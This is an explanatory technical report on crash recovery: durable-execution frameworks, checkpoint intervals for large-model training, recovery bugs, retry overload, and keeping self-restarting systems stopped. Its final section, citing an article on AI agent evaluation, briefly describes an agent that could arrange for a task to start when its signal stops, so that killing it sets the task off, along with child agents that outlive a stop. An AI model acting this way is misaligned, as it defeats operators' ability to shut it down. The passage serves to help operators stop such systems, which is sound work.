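A framework can return only the results it has recorded. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes a worker that completes a step and crashes just before reporting it. The history does not show the step as completed, so Temporal runs it again. The company guarantees that the step will appear to the function as completed exactly once, but the step itself may run several times. Two runs can overlap because Temporal relies on a timeout to detect a lost step. If the first worker is only slow, it may still be running the step, such as charging a card, when the second one starts.

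Recording a step before running it replaces the risk of repeating it with the risk of skipping it. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* describes a setting that makes the framework store a start record before it runs the step. If the process is then killed, and the programmer has also turned off retries, the replay reports the step as interrupted instead of running it again. This guarantees that the step runs at most once, not exactly once as AWS says in one place, because a kill between the start record and the charge means that the step never runs. The report of an interruption does not show whether the charge happened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a task in this position stop and ask a person to check the outside system.

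As with an idempotency key, if a step's effect and its record are in the same database, one transaction can commit both, so that a kill can't leave one without the other. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews several systems for multi-step tasks and finds that a local transaction or a replay log does not by itself guarantee anything about outside effects. Each system either adds another mechanism, such as compensations or completion records, or excludes outside calls from its guarantee.

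A function that may be replayed also has to use the same idempotency keys each time. AWS recommends generating a random key in its own recorded step before the charge. Temporal suggests building the key from the run and step identifiers, which stay the same across retries.

Programmers also have to decide how much work to put in one step. Temporal gives the example of a step that looks up a value in a database, calls another service and writes the answer to a file. If the write fails, the retry repeats all three actions. If each action is a separate step, only the write runs again, but the history is longer, and every replay has to go through it from the beginning.

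## How often should a long computation save its state?

Training a large language model takes weeks, and nearly all of the progress is in the memory of the machines doing the work. The program therefore saves a checkpoint from time to time, and after a kill it loads the latest one and repeats the work done since. Recording the result of every step and replaying the record, as durable execution frameworks do, would be impractical because each step changes billions of numbers. Unlike a training checkpoint, a database's log checkpoint only limits how far back recovery must read. Saving training checkpoints more often reduces the work repeated after a kill but increases the time spent copying.

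### What a checkpoint must contain

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In each step, the program runs a batch of text through the model and calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the error. A part of the program called the optimizer then changes the weights. Common optimizers such as Adam keep two running averages for every weight and use them to set the size of each change.

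| Item | What happens if it is missing after a restart |
|---|---|
| Weights | Training starts again from nothing |
| Optimizer state | The averages start again at zero, so the first changes are the wrong size and the error may jump |
| Step number and learning-rate schedule | The program may make changes that are far too large for a nearly finished model |
| State of the random number generators | Training continues with different random choices, so engineers cannot reproduce the run exactly |
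| Position in the data | The program trains on some text twice or skips some |

The last two omissions produce no error message. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) requires the same batches and random numbers for an exact recovery, because small disturbances can silently lead training to a different result. Meta's engineers also require that a run neither skip nor repeat any batch. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes their system, which saves the weights and optimizer state every 100 steps but saves the position in the data after every step, because it is so small. After a full restart, the run must use the position saved at the same step as the weights.

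The size of a checkpoint depends on the number of bytes stored per weight. A typical program stores a precise copy of each weight in 4 bytes, the two averages in 4 bytes each, and sometimes a rougher working copy in 2 bytes, for a total of 12 to 14 bytes. Measured sizes agree. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) reports 1,295 gigabytes per save for a model with 102 billion weights, or 12.7 bytes each. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a small Tamil language model, gives about 33 gigabytes for 2.5 billion weights, or 13 bytes each. A checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, would take 5 to 6 terabytes.

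Meta's storage for Llama 3 could sustain 2 terabytes per second, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so writing that much would take about three seconds at best. Real saves are often slower than the hardware allows. On Lablup's cluster, they averaged 16 percent of the storage's maximum write speed. Dozens of machines wrote at once, and the average write request spent 93 percent of its time in a queue.

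### The Young and Daly rule

Young published a simple rule for the best interval in 1974, and Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, refined it. Let d be the time for which each save stops the computation, t the computing time between saves, and M the mean time between failures. Saving costs d for every t of work. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval and destroys t/2 of work, and this happens once in every M. The lost fraction is therefore about

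d/t + t/(2M)

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest where its slope, −d/t² + 1/(2M), is zero, which gives

t = √(2dM)

At this interval the two terms are equal, and together they come to √(2d/M).

Meta's Llama 3 training run, for example, had 466 interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, 47 of them planned and 419 unexpected. Dividing 1,296 hours by the 419 unexpected interruptions gives an M of about 3.1 hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 2.78 hours for this run, which matches a count of all 466. Operators can save just before a planned stop, so planned interruptions don't belong in M.

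| Pause for each save | Best interval | Time lost to saves and repeated work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 15 seconds | 9.6 minutes | 5% |
| 5 seconds | 5.6 minutes | 3% |

A restart after each failure takes time R, which adds R/M to the fraction of time lost. With ten-minute restarts, the Llama 3 run would have lost another 5.4 percent of its time. Meta reports that the run spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training. If restarts took ten minutes, less than 5 percent was left for saves and repeated work, and by the rule each pause to save must have been shorter than about 12 seconds.

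Engineers do not need to know M precisely, because an interval twice or half the best length increases the loss by only a quarter. Lablup compared the rule with a real run on 480 GPUs, where M was 56.2 hours. The run had three phases, in which the model trained on progressively longer stretches of text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Text length | Pause | Interval used | Best interval | Loss | Loss at best interval |
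|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 18 seconds | 134 minutes | 45 minutes | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 32,000 tokens | 32 seconds | 199 minutes | 60 minutes | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 100,000 tokens | 30 seconds | 82 minutes | 58 minutes | 1.8% | 1.7% |

This run saved its state at intervals three times too long, which wasted about 0.9 percent of its time in the first phase and 1.4 percent in the second. A failed session lost about 59 minutes of work on average, and loading the checkpoint and data at the next start took another 33 minutes.

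Other developers use the same rule. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the trillion-weight model Ling-1T, derives it in slightly different notation and gives an interval of 48 minutes. Once the interval is right, an operator can reduce the loss further only by shortening the pause or making failures rarer. *GoCkpt* (2025) similarly concludes that the time needed to save and load a checkpoint is a more basic problem than the choice of interval.

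### Failures in larger clusters

If every GPU fails independently at the same rate, M is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. *SPARe* (2026) cites measurements that confirm this for jobs with more than 32 GPUs. The failure rate per GPU differs greatly between clusters, as the last column of this table shows. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes the figure for 1,024 GPUs from Meta, and the last two rows come from Salpekar and colleagues.

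| Job | Mean time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Lablup, 480 GPUs | 56.2 hours | 27,000 |
| Meta, 1,024 GPUs | 7.9 hours | 8,000 |
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.6 hours | 83,000 |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 30,000 |

Different ways of counting interruptions explain part of this tenfold range, but an operator who used another cluster's M could still be far off.

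With a failure every 18 minutes and a five-second pause, the rule gives an interval of 1.7 minutes and a loss of nearly 10 percent. Restarts waste much more time at that scale. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting all the GPUs together took up to ten minutes, which can leave only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent, for training. Part of the restart is reconnecting the GPUs to each other, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

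### Where the rule breaks down

The derivation assumes that the interval is much shorter than M and that a program never fails twice in quick succession. Daly removed these assumptions and obtained

t = √(2dM) × [1 + ⅓√(d/2M) + ⅑(d/2M)] − d

when d is less than 2M, and t = M when it is not. A computation that uses this interval takes at most 0.2 percent longer than it would with the exact optimum. Daly compared the formula with simulations of a 500-hour computation that needed five minutes for each save and ten for each restart.

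| Mean time between failures | Young's rule | Daly's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 120 minutes | 117 minutes |
| 6 hours | 60 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 12.2 minutes | 9.1 minutes |

In the last case the simple estimate of lost time fails completely, because many failures occur while the program is still recovering from the previous one. Under Daly's fuller model, the computation takes about five times as long as it would without failures. A better interval between saves hardly helps, so the operator needs faster saves, faster restarts or more reliable machines.

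Researchers disagree about whether restart time should influence the interval. Restart time appeared in Daly's first approximation but dropped out of the fuller model, in which slow restarts lengthen the run without changing the best interval. *SPARe* applies Young's rule only to runs in which repeated work is the main loss. When restarts are the main loss, it instead uses a formula that maximizes the share of time the system is available.

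Some errors, such as wrong numbers from a faulty processor that keeps running, are found only at the next check. The program then loses all its work since the last good checkpoint, rather than half an interval on average, so the second term becomes t/M and the best interval shrinks to √(dM). *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives this version for programs that verify their work at each checkpoint. Without such verification, the program may save the wrong numbers, and the operator then has to go back to an older checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven machines, and some of the investigations took days. Operators therefore have reason to keep old checkpoints, but these take up a lot of space. During Lablup's 55 days of measurements, the stored data grew by about 510 terabytes, mainly because of checkpoints.

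Failures are also less evenly spread than the rule assumes. Lablup found that operators often stopped a run shortly after a save, losing only a few minutes of work, while unexpected failures could erase two or three hours of it.

### One consistent state from many machines

When a computation runs on several machines, saving their states at uncoordinated times can lose or duplicate data. Suppose account A is on one machine, account B is on another, and a message transfers 100 from A to B. If the first machine saves its state after sending the message and the second saves before receiving it, the 100 is missing from both saved states. If the first saves before sending and the second saves after receiving, the 100 appears in both.

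A snapshot is consistent if every message it shows as received also appears as sent. It must also include messages that were still on their way. Chandy and Lamport published a method for taking such a snapshot without stopping the machines in 1985:

1. One machine saves its own state and sends a marker over each of its outgoing connections.
2. A machine that receives a marker for the first time saves its own state and sends markers over all its outgoing connections.
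3. It then records the messages that arrive on each of its other connections until a marker arrives there too.
4. The saved states and the recorded messages together form the snapshot.

In the transfer from A to B, if the first machine saves before it sends the 100, its marker reaches the second machine before the money does, so the second machine also saves before receiving the money. If the first machine saves after sending the 100, the money arrives before the marker and is included either in B's saved balance or among the recorded messages. The method needs connections that deliver every message once and in order. The snapshot may combine states that never existed at the same instant, but the computation could have passed through that combination.

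Model training usually needs no markers. All the GPUs exchange gradients at the end of each step, so they can save at the same step number, when no relevant messages are in transit. If one machine fails while writing its part, the checkpoint is incomplete and the other machines' parts are useless for that step. The program therefore has to keep the previous checkpoint until every part of the new one is in durable storage, and only then mark the new one as complete.

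Copies of checkpoints need the same care. *Agaram 2.5B* describes a training run on a rented machine with eight GPUs, where each new checkpoint was copied to the developers' own computer. Each copy took 30 to 70 minutes, and the copying program kept it only after a second pass found nothing left to transfer. At the end of training, the rented machine waited for a marker file confirming that the final checkpoint was safe before shutting down.

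### Saving while the computation continues

A program can shorten the pause by saving in two stages. It first copies the state from the GPUs to the machine's main memory, then writes that copy to storage while training continues. The weights must not change during the first stage, or the copy would mix weights from two training steps. CheckFreq, a system from 2021, worked this way and adjusted the interval between saves during the run to keep the overhead within a limit.

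According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), the background write typically takes several minutes on large systems, while the pause lasts only seconds. The d in Young's rule is the pause. But a failure during the background write leaves only the previous checkpoint, so if the write takes time b, a failure loses t/2 + b of work on average. For Llama 3's value of M, a three-minute background write would add a loss of 1.6 percent.

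Memory is much faster than remote storage, so Gemini, a 2023 research system unrelated to Google's model of the same name, kept checkpoints in the main memory of other machines in the cluster. Wan and colleagues developed the idea further at ByteDance with ByteRobust, which sends copies between machines when training leaves the network idle. They tested it on 16,384 GPUs with a model of 256 billion weights, saving after every step.

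| Method | Pause for each save | Training speed compared with no saves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary save that stops training | 12.98 seconds | 43% |
| In memory, using Gemini's method | 0.18 seconds | 97% |
| ByteRobust | 0.02 seconds | 99% |

If each save pauses the computation for 0.02 seconds and the mean time between failures is the same as in Llama 3's training, Young's rule gives an interval of 21 seconds between saves. A step in Meta's largest runs takes about 20 seconds, so saving after every step is close to optimal for those runs.

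A checkpoint in memory survives the death of the training process, but not of the machine that holds it. *PHOENIX* (2026) points out that earlier in-memory systems relied on the copy still being accessible after a failure, which it isn't if the machine never comes back. ByteRobust therefore keeps a second copy on another machine. When engineers cannot quickly find the faulty machine in a group that works closely together, ByteRobust removes the whole group, so it places each backup outside all the groups that the original's machine belongs to.

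A building-wide power cut erases every copy in memory. *TierCheck* (2026) describes a compromise that saves small records of recent changes often and full copies less often, and spreads them across a machine's own memory, other machines' memory and remote storage. The run then loses little time to common failures, and a rare disaster delays it longer but does not end it.

### Recovery from the machines that survive

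Large training runs usually keep several replicas of the model. Each replica trains on a different part of the batch, and the replicas combine their gradients before changing the weights. All the replicas therefore have the same weights after each step, so when one fails, the others still hold the state it lost.

Just-in-time checkpointing, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024, saves state after a failure instead of before it. When one process stops responding, the surviving processes detect this and write a checkpoint, so the run loses about one step of work. If everything loses power at once, no process is left to write one, so the run still needs occasional ordinary checkpoints.

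Salpekar and colleagues go further and let the surviving replicas carry on training. Suppose that replica 3 fails at step 96 and is ready to return when the others are about to begin step 100:

1. The replicas report their step numbers, which shows that replica 3 is behind.
2. Replicas 0 to 2 train on step 100 as usual. Meanwhile, replica 3 copies the state from the end of step 99 directly from them.
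3. At the end of step 100, replica 3 contributes a gradient of zero, and the others contribute their real gradients.
4. All four apply the same combined gradient to the same weights, so they are identical again and begin step 101 together.

A database replica could not catch up like this, because it would have to carry out the changes it had missed. In an experiment with about 98,000 GPUs, the method cut the delay after a failure from ten minutes to three. With one failure every 18 minutes, it raised effective training time from 44 to 80 percent. The replicas train on less data than usual in some steps. The researchers found no significant effect on the quality of the finished model in experiments with 256 GPUs, and extrapolated from these to the full scale.

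Google trained Gemini 2.5 with a similar method. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), after a local failure the system continues with fewer groups of chips, at about 97 percent of normal speed, until the missing group returns. It loses tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more when it had to wait for replacements.

Often the hardware is undamaged and only the process has died. Wan and colleagues found that retrying resolved 22.7 percent of the failures in 19 large jobs. Kim and colleagues built Leto for such cases. It keeps the weights in GPU memory owned by a separate process on the same machine, so they survive when the training process dies, and a replacement process is ready to take over.

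A kill in the middle of an update is hard to recover from because some weights have changed and others have not. Leto divides the update into chunks and commits each one together with the information needed to repair it. After a kill, it restores the interrupted chunk and continues from the last committed one, much as a database recovers an interrupted transaction. In tests with one failure every ten minutes, Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpointing systems in the comparison. It still depends on ordinary checkpoints when hardware fails.

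Developers measure goodput, or effective training time, as the share of time that goes into useful training. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives 97 percent for the first Gemini model and 93 percent for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on a larger scale.

| Run | Processors | Share of time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | More than 90% |
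| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | Up to 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Several groups of 8,960 | 93% |
| Meta, ordinary restarts | About 32,000 | 95 to 97% |
| Meta, surviving replicas continue | About 98,000 | 80% |

The companies don't all define useful time in the same way, so small differences between their figures mean little. The high figures for runs with around 10,000 to 30,000 processors suggest that checkpoints and quick restarts are enough at that scale. At 100,000 processors, even Meta's improved method leaves a fifth of the time unused.

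### Training on machines that may be taken away

Preemptible or spot machines are cheap cloud machines that the provider can reclaim at any time. In Young's rule, a reclaimed machine counts as a failure and so lowers M. Suppose a group loses one machine an hour on average, each save takes 30 seconds and each restart takes five minutes. The run then loses about 13 percent of its time to saves and repeated work and 8 percent to restarts. If the machines cost 70 percent less than usual, each hour of useful work still costs only about 38 percent of the normal price.

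A warning lets the program save its state before the machine stops, if the save is short enough. Writing the 33 gigabytes of *Agaram 2.5B* within a 30-second notice would require a write speed of at least 1.1 gigabytes per second. Saving before a stop also helps on ordinary clusters. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes how developers training a model with 123 billion weights reduced the work lost by saving more often and by adding a graceful stop that saved the current state. The program still needs regular checkpoints because a warning may not come.

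Cloud companies may reclaim many machines at once, which can erase checkpoints kept in other machines' memory. Several systems try to keep training through such losses. In Bamboo, each machine also does some of another's work, so it can take over if the other disappears. Oobleck prepares plans in advance for different numbers of machines, and Parcae rearranges the work before an expected loss. Wan and colleagues note that these systems support only some of the ways of dividing a model among machines.

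### Saving a whole process from outside

Training programs contain code that selects what to save. CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace), a Linux tool, can save a program that has no such code. It freezes a process and its children, then writes an image containing their memory, register contents and a list of their open files. It can later recreate the processes from the image, and they continue from the instruction they had reached.

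This is convenient for a long calculation that uses only its own memory, but less suitable for training on many GPUs. Kim and colleagues explain that some GPU resources and connections belong to a particular process, so a replacement process has to create its own. A program's own checkpoint is also easier to move to different machines, because it leaves out everything the program can rebuild.

The image does not include the state of anything outside the process. For an open file, it normally contains the file's name and the process's position in it, but not the contents, which may have changed before the restore. CRIU can save one end of a network connection, but the program at the other end keeps running and may have closed the connection. Passwords and leases in the restored memory may have expired.

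A restored process also has no record of anything it did after the image was saved. Suppose the bank program reads A's balance of 500, and CRIU then saves an image. The program writes 400 and dies. Another customer deposits 50, which makes the balance 450. The restored program still has 500 in memory, so it writes 400 and erases the deposit. If it had sent a payment after the image was saved, it would send it again. The same can happen with an AI agent restored from a saved conversation.

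## How often does recovery itself go wrong?

All the methods so far rely on correct recovery code and on a disk that keeps the data it has confirmed as written. Researchers have found many cases in which one or the other failed. They have mostly counted bugs rather than restarts, so their results show how recovery goes wrong but not what share of recoveries fail.

### Assumptions about the file system

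POSIX, the standard for file operations on Unix-like systems, leaves open much of what a file must contain after a power cut. As a result, some file systems keep writes in order, while others may store a later write before an earlier one.

Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues (2014), in *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal*, tested how far eleven widely used applications relied on behaviour that not every file system provides. Their tool recorded the system calls an application made during a typical task and worked out which states a crash could leave on disk. It then ran the application's recovery on those states and checked the data. They found 60 vulnerabilities, of which 25 could prevent the application from opening its data, 12 could lose data, and 5 could silently produce wrong results. In Git, a crash could leave a rename on disk without the data written before it, and all later commits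 to the repository would then fail.

SQLite had no vulnerabilities when it used a write-ahead log, and PostgreSQL had one. Git had nine and Mercurial, a similar program, had ten, but neither was designed to guarantee safety in a crash. These results support Candea and Fox's advice to leave durable data to a few specialised stores, although one version of LevelDB, one such store, also had ten. The researchers assumed an unusually permissive file system. On the real file systems they considered, between 10 and 31 of the vulnerabilities remained.

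### The flush that failed

PostgreSQL had a more serious problem with flushing. At each checkpoint, it writes changed pages to its table files, flushes them, and then discards the log records it no longer needs. In March 2018, Ringer (2018), in *PostgreSQL's handling of fsync() errors is unsafe and risks data loss*, told its developers about a user whose data had been corrupted after a storage error. The failure worked as follows:

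1. PostgreSQL asked Linux to flush a table file, and the disk failed to store one page.
2. Linux reported the error but marked its copy of the page as clean, as if the page had reached the disk.
3. PostgreSQL tried the flush again. Linux had nothing left to write, so it reported success.
4. PostgreSQL discarded the log records from which it could have rebuilt the page.

PostgreSQL used fsync incorrectly for 20 years. According to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors*, PostgreSQL now crashes deliberately when a flush fails, so that it restarts and repeats the work from the log. The developers of MySQL and MongoDB made similar changes. This is close to crash-only design, because the program stops and recovers when it encounters an error it cannot interpret.

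Even this remedy can fail. For *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?*, Rebello, Patel and colleagues made individual disk writes fail on three Linux file systems, then simulated the file systems' reactions while running five applications. None of the five handled every failure correctly. Redis did not check whether a flush had succeeded, even at its strictest setting. PostgreSQL crashed and restarted as intended, but its recovery read the log through the kernel's memory, which could still contain a record that had never reached the disk. PostgreSQL could then restore a transaction that it had reported as failed. Restarting the whole machine would have cleared that memory. The researchers advise programs to recover only from what is on disk.

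A contributor to the OpenLDAP developers' list objected that the test was invalid for LMDB, a database that commits by writing a single page. But the definition of fsync still doesn't specify the state of the data after the call fails, as Despair Labs' *fsync() after open() is an elaborate no-op* (2025) notes.

### Recovery across several machines

When one machine in a group crashes, the others have to notice, take over its work and let it rejoin later. *An Empirical Study on Crash Recovery Bugs in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2018) analysed 103 bugs in this process from four open-source systems: ZooKeeper, which coordinates other programs; Hadoop MapReduce, which runs large computations; and the databases Cassandra and HBase.

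| Cause | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or faulty saved data | 17 | A server applies a change in memory without logging it, then loses it in a crash |
| Crash or restart not noticed in time | 18 | A job manager restarts so quickly that other machines do not notice it has lost its records |
| Wrong conclusion about the current state | 17 | A restarted server counts old votes and makes itself leader |
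| Wrong or incomplete repair | 29 | A dead worker's entry stays in a list and blocks its replacement |
| Recovery conflicts with other work | 22 | Two procedures handle the same crash and assign the dead server's data twice |

Thirty-eight percent of the bugs made machines or the whole cluster unavailable, and 21 percent lost or damaged data. Systems that use microreboots risk the same problem as the job manager that restarted too quickly, because a faster restart leaves other components less time to detect the crash.

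In 15 cases, the failure required another crash during recovery. For example, one server locked a dead server's data to take it over, then died too, and the data stayed locked. ARIES was designed to survive repeated kills during recovery, but many repair programs were not. *Towards Robust File System Checkers* (Gatla, Hameed and colleagues, 2018) points out that people commonly assume a file-system checker will finish its repair without interruption.

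Twelve of the 103 fixes for these bugs were incomplete: two missed some cases, four introduced new bugs, and six only made the failure less likely. The bugs date from 2011 to 2014, but later tools found more in the same software. *Common Data Guided Crash Injection for Cloud Systems* reports six in ZooKeeper, HBase and the Hadoop file system HDFS, and *FaultFuzz* found five in the same three systems.

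### Error handlers that nobody had tested

Many failures begin with an error that the program detects and then handles badly. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly selected failures in Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. In 48 of them, all or most users lost access or data. Mishandling of non-fatal errors caused 92 percent of these 48 failures.

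The researchers judged that simple tests of the error-handling code could have revealed the fault in 58 percent of the catastrophic cases. Some handlers only logged the error. Another had only a log message and a "TODO" comment where the cleanup code should have been. On the rare occasions when the central resource manager restarted, jobs hung and an operator had to go through 4,000 machines to kill the leftover processes.

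In 8 percent of the catastrophic failures, the error handler shut down too much of the system. For example, a temporary fault in HDFS's central server made every data server exit. Stopping a component on an unexplained error works only if the rest of the system keeps running, and the whole service goes down if every machine stops on the same error.

### Testing every possible crash

Recovery is hard to test because a crash can leave so many different states. The bank transfer's two unflushed writes could leave any of four states after a power cut. With n such writes there are 2ⁿ possible states, so 20 writes give more than a million.

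In *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing* (2018), Mohan, Martinez and colleagues narrowed the search for crash bugs by studying 26 that users had reported in Linux file systems over five years. Every bug involved a crash just after a flush, and most needed no more than three file operations on a new file system. They therefore generated every short sequence of operations within set limits, simulated a crash after each flush, and checked whether the flushed files survived.

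"Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing" (2018) describes tools that found 24 of 26 known crash-consistency bugs and 10 new ones, seven of which had been in Linux since 2014. The tools also found a bug that lost data in FSCQ, a file system that its developers had mathematically verified. At the time, only 26 of the 482 general tests in the standard Linux file-system suite tested crashes.

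Larger applications need a different way to limit the search. *Scalable and Accurate Application-Level Crash-Consistency Testing via Representative Testing* (Gu, Neal and colleagues, 2025) presents Pathfinder, a tool that groups updates performing the same kind of task and tests representative examples. It found 18 bugs, seven of them new, in eight production-ready systems. In the database applications, it found four times as many bugs in two hours as Pillai and colleagues' tool. But the method can miss a bug when similar-looking updates behave differently. The survey *Testing Storage-System Correctness* (2026) still lists the rapid growth in possible crash states as an inherent problem for these tests.

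### Overload that outlasts its cause

Recovery can also fail when every program works as designed. Suppose a server handles up to 1,000 requests per second in order of arrival, and clients make 700 new requests per second. If a client gets no reply within one second, it tries again, up to three times.

If the server pauses for five seconds, 9,800 attempts build up in its queue. When it resumes, it works through requests whose senders have already given up. New requests wait behind them and also time out, so senders try each one four times. The server now receives 2,800 attempts per second and can handle only 1,000, so it stays overloaded.

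In general, if r is the number of new requests per second and each client retries up to k times, the load when every attempt fails is

r × (1 + k)

The server cannot clear its queue while this exceeds its capacity. In the example, r would have to fall below 250, although the same server handled 700 easily before the pause.

| Retry policy | Attempts per second after the pause | Result |
|---|---|---|
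| No retries | 700 | Replies arrive in time again after about 8 seconds |
| Retries limited to 10 percent of new requests | 770 | Replies arrive in time again after about 12 seconds |
| Up to three retries per request | 2,800 | The server stays overloaded |

Restarting the server empties its queue, but the clients keep retrying. In the first second after the restart, the server again receives 2,800 attempts and handles 1,000, which leaves nearly two seconds of work in the queue, and the overload returns.

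Bronson and colleagues named this condition a metastable failure in 2021, and Huang and colleagues studied real cases of it in 2022. In *Vicious Cycles in Distributed Software Systems* (2023), Qian, Fan and colleagues examined 33 real cases of a closely related problem, in which an event slows a system down and the slowdown causes more such events. They say these cycles often lead to large cloud outages that are hard to end.

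Clients can reduce the danger with backoff, waiting longer before each retry, usually with some random variation so that they don't all return at once. After a short fault, this gives the server time to clear its queue. In a long outage, however, every request still leads to four attempts, so backoff does not lower the average load. A retry budget, like the 10 percent limit in the table, does lower it. Limits at each layer also matter, because if three services in a chain each make up to four attempts, one request can become 64 at the last service. The server can also discard requests whose time-to-live has expired, so that it works only for clients that are still waiting.

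Automatic restarts need similar limits. Suppose four servers can together handle 1,000 requests per second and are receiving 700, and a monitor restarts two of them because they respond slowly. The other two can handle only 500 requests per second, so they slow down as well, and the monitor may restart them next. A cap on how many servers can restart at once prevents this.

### When the saved state causes the crash

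Restarting a program does not help if something in its durable state makes it crash, because it reads the same data each time and crashes again. Engineers call this a crash loop. Mohan, Martinez and colleagues describe one such bug in btrfs, a Linux file system. A user deletes a file name, creates a new file with the same name and flushes it to disk just before a power cut. During recovery, btrfs tries to delete the old name twice, fails, and cannot open the disk. Restarting the machine repeats the error, so the user needs a separate repair tool.

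A process killed at the wrong moment can leave a state from which recovery fails. In one of the bugs that Gao and colleagues studied, a MapReduce job finished, deleted its working files and then reported completion to the resource manager. If it crashed between the last two steps, the manager started a replacement, which failed because the files were gone. If the job had reported completion first, a crash before the deletion would at worst have left unneeded files behind.

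If a task crashes the worker that takes it, the queue makes the task available again, and it crashes another worker. The usual remedy is to count the attempts and, after, say, three, set the task aside for a person to examine. The worker has to store the new count before it starts the task, because a crash would prevent it from storing the count afterwards.

Increasing the delay between restarts, as Kubernetes does, reduces the wasted work but does not end the loop. Capping the number of restarts ends it, but somebody must then repair the data or restore an older copy. Skipping the damaged record is risky in a database log because later records may depend on it.

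### Does regular killing make recovery reliable?

Candea and Fox expected recovery code to become more reliable if programs ran it at every start. Pillai and colleagues offer some indirect support. The vulnerabilities that an ordinary process crash could expose seemed less harmful than the others, and they suggest this is because developers can easily test for them. RocksDB's developers crash their database at random while it runs test workloads, and Gu and colleagues describe a bug that this testing caught. In a rare case, the database failed to flush a directory after renaming a file, so a crash could lose the file that showed where its other records were.

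But killing processes tests only part of recovery. A process crash can expose only 6 of the 60 vulnerabilities that Pillai and colleagues found. Most of the others involved reordered or unflushed writes, which a team that tests only with SIGKILL would miss.

Of the 103 bugs in the study by Gao and colleagues, 71 required a machine to crash at a particular point in its own work or another machine's. The other 32 could occur when a machine crashed in a quiet, consistent state. If a bug appears only when a kill comes within a certain 10 milliseconds of each minute, a random kill has a 1 in 6,000 chance of triggering it. A company that kills 100 processes a day would need about 60 days on average to find that bug. With a program on a single machine that restarts once a day, finding it would take more than 16 years on average. Gao and colleagues recommend crashing machines at deliberately chosen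 moments, such as in the middle of a file write or during recovery from an earlier crash.

Some companies inject faults into their live services. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, for example, shuts down production servers at random. This tests the real software under real load, including the monitors and retry rules that a small test may leave out. It shows whether the service survives the injected failures, but not whether it survives others, such as a failed flush or a corrupted log. Hadoop's developers already had a framework for injecting errors in tests, and Yuan and colleagues note that the failures they studied were probably ones that such tools had missed.

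None of these studies compares programs that operators kill regularly with similar programs that they rarely kill. Such a comparison would need the total number of recoveries as well as the number that failed, because a program that restarts a thousand times as often may have more failed recoveries even if each recovery is much less likely to fail.

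## How can a system that restarts itself be made to stay stopped?

From the outside, a deliberate kill looks like a crash. After either one, a supervisor, a program that watches others and repairs failures, starts a new process. Crash-only design depends on these restarts, but they also undo the kill when an operator wants the work to end. The operator then has to disable everything that could restart the work, some of which may run on other people's machines.

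### What brings the work back

Many Linux services run under a service manager called systemd, which their owners can configure to restart a service whenever it dies. If an operator sends SIGKILL to the service's process, systemd starts it again. If the operator tells systemd to stop the service, it stays down, because systemd does not apply the restart setting to a stop that was requested through it. A service that starts at boot will still return when the machine restarts, unless the operator also disables starting at boot.

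In Kubernetes, a controller compares the number of running pods with the number the owner requested. If the owner requested three pods and deletes one, the controller creates another. To end the work, the owner has to set the requested number to zero.

| Mechanism | What sets it off | How to keep the work stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Service manager | The process has died | Tell the manager to stop the service and not to start it at boot |
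| Kubernetes controller | Fewer pods are running than the owner requested | Set the requested number to zero |
| Erlang supervisor | A child process has died | Tell the supervisor to end the child |
| Message queue | No worker has confirmed the task in time | Delete the message, or make workers check for a stop before they begin |
| Standby machine | The main machine has gone silent | Disable the takeover first |
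| Timer | The scheduled time has come | Delete the schedule |
| Child agent | Nothing; it never stopped | Find it and stop it separately |
| Trigger on a lost signal | A regular signal has ceased | Disable the trigger first |

The last row comes from *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026), an article on testing AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. An agent might configure a program to start a task when the agent's regular signal stops arriving, so killing the agent starts the task. Lu's rule is to disable such a task before stopping the agent. If the agent provides a service that must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over first.

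A system that restarts itself needs an explicit instruction to stop, even if it limits restarts. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a program that stops restarting an agent's engine after three exits in a row. This limit ends a crash loop, but if an operator kills the engine once, the program starts a new one. In Erlang, reaching the limit may cause the supervisor above to restart a larger part of the program.

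### Record, withdraw, kill

A stop record is a durable note, kept outside the process, that the work is to stay stopped. Everything that can start the work has to read it first. With such a record, an operator can stop the work in three steps:

1. Write the stop record.
2. Withdraw the work's authority by revoking its credentials and telling receivers to reject its requests.
3. Kill the process and any children it has started.

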